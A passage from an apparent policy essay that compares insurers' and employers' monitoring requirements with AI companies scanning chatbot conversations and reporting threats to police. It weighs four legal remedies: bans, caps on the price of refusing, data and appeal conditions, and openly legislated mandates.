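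Brinsa objects that Anthropic's policies explain what it may do with a conversation but not who decides, how quickly, by what standard, or what happens to the conversations that staff read and do not report. The San Francisco case, in which security guards stopped a man in the company's lobby who said that an executive would be killed, shows why these details matter. Brinsa does not argue that Anthropic should have kept quiet, but a delay from Friday to Tuesday seems long if the company believed the threat was real. If it had doubts, its users would want to know how it resolved them.

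The monitoring does not meet the test for effective compulsion for most people, because they can do without a chatbot, and those with the equipment and skill can run a model on their own computer. Ball notes that developers often cannot monitor the use of models they have released for download. An employee whose company tells her to use a particular chatbot is in a weaker position, because she may lose her job if she refuses.

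Yet the case for safeguards seems just as strong here as in trucking. The woman in Florida was free not to use Claude, but that does not explain why the company should be able to report people under a standard it has not published. Severe consequences can justify safeguards even when nobody had to sign a contract. A criminal court will now give her a hearing, but someone a company bans or reports who is never charged may not get one.

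The number of referrals is weak evidence of how well this system works. Suppose software checks 100 million conversations a day, and 100 of them contain a serious threat. It catches 90 of these and wrongly flags one in every 100,000 of the rest, or about 1,000 conversations. Staff would read roughly 1,090 conversations a day, 92% of them harmless. If they mistakenly reported 1% of the harmless ones, the police would receive about ten false reports a day. To judge a real system, the public would need to know how many conversations staff read, how many they reported, and how often the police found a real danger.

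AI companies reasonably object that publishing the exact words or scores that trigger a review would let dangerous users avoid them. But a company could publish who makes the decision, how soon, and what kind of evidence it requires without revealing how the software works.

Private rules also change quickly in this field. In the same October announcement, OpenAI said that within weeks it would start restricting what ChatGPT says about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. A legislature could not have acted so fast, but a historian who studies such attacks had no chance to object before OpenAI decided.

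So far, each company sets its own policy on monitoring users. Private governance could replace these with a common policy. Ball lists monitoring users for illicit requests among the safeguards that a system for governing advanced AI might include. If certification bodies required it, developers would have to scan conversations to keep their protection from lawsuits. The public might learn more about the scanning if the bodies published their standards, but users would have fewer unmonitored products to choose from.

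### Four remedies

#### Ban the requirement

A legislature can ban companies from making monitoring a condition of a contract. A ban that covers insurers, employers and customers is the clearest protection for drivers who face the same camera clause everywhere. It works best when the monitoring is intrusive and the evidence for it is weak, as with filming drivers' faces.

A ban can also remove an offer that somebody wants, such as Owen's black box policy. It does not stop unravelling, because companies can still charge people more for refusing. A ban on scanning would also stop AI companies from catching real threats.

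#### Cap the price of refusing

The law could limit how much more insurers charge for an untracked policy than for a tracked one. In the example of Owen and Priya, the tracked policy costs £1,700, the untracked one costs £2,400, and each of them can afford £1,800. A 20% cap would lower the untracked price to £2,040, which is still more than either can afford. A 5% cap would lower it to £1,785, so both could refuse the tracking box.

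If untracked drivers really cost £2,400 to insure, the insurer would lose £615 on each of them. It would have to charge tracked drivers more or stop selling to young people. A cap is therefore safest where the extra charge is mostly profit.

Capping the extra fee for avoiding monitoring doesn't suit conversation scanning. A company that sold an unscanned chatbot for a small extra fee would attract many people who value privacy, along with the few people the scanning is meant to find.

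#### Set conditions on data and appeals

A third option lets companies require monitoring but limits what they do with it. The law could make them publish the rule, collect no more data than they need, delete it by a fixed date, and let people contest decisions before an independent reviewer. These conditions would apply whether the monitoring requirement came from an insurer, a customer or an AI company, so the driver in the thought experiment would always get some of a statute's safeguards.

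For AI companies, suitable conditions might include figures on how many conversations staff read and report, a right to appeal a ban, and a duty to tell people they were reported once doing so can no longer endanger anyone or harm an investigation. Companies could still call the police about a threat.

Such conditions cost less than a ban and let Owen keep his policy, but they do not give anyone a right to refuse. An appeal also does little for a driver who has lost his job by the time he wins. A rule that kept him in work or on paid leave until the appeal ended would cost the employer more but make the appeal useful.

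#### Legislate the mandate openly

If nearly everyone has to accept the monitoring, a legislature can debate it and make it law. Supporters of the monitoring would then have to produce evidence in public, including evidence about people who never volunteered, and constitutional limits on searches would apply more readily.

US federal law already requires technology companies to report child sexual abuse material that they find, but it does not require them to look for it. OpenAI voluntarily searches for it. In November 2026, its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new detection tool and support for police investigators. Almost everyone agrees that this material is harmful, as almost everyone agreed that exploding boilers were. Threats are harder to judge because the people reading them have to tell a plan from a joke or a diary entry.

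A duty to report threats would need carefully designed penalties. If a company faced a $1 million fine for missing a real threat and nothing for a false report, its safest choice would be to report every doubtful conversation. Companies already face some of this pressure from legal disputes over whether they do too much or too little to prevent violence, as Tech Times UK reports.

If a legislature debated the camera rule and rejected it, that vote would not bind private parties, and every insurer could still require the camera. Legislators who think drivers should be free to refuse would also have to ban insurers from requiring it.
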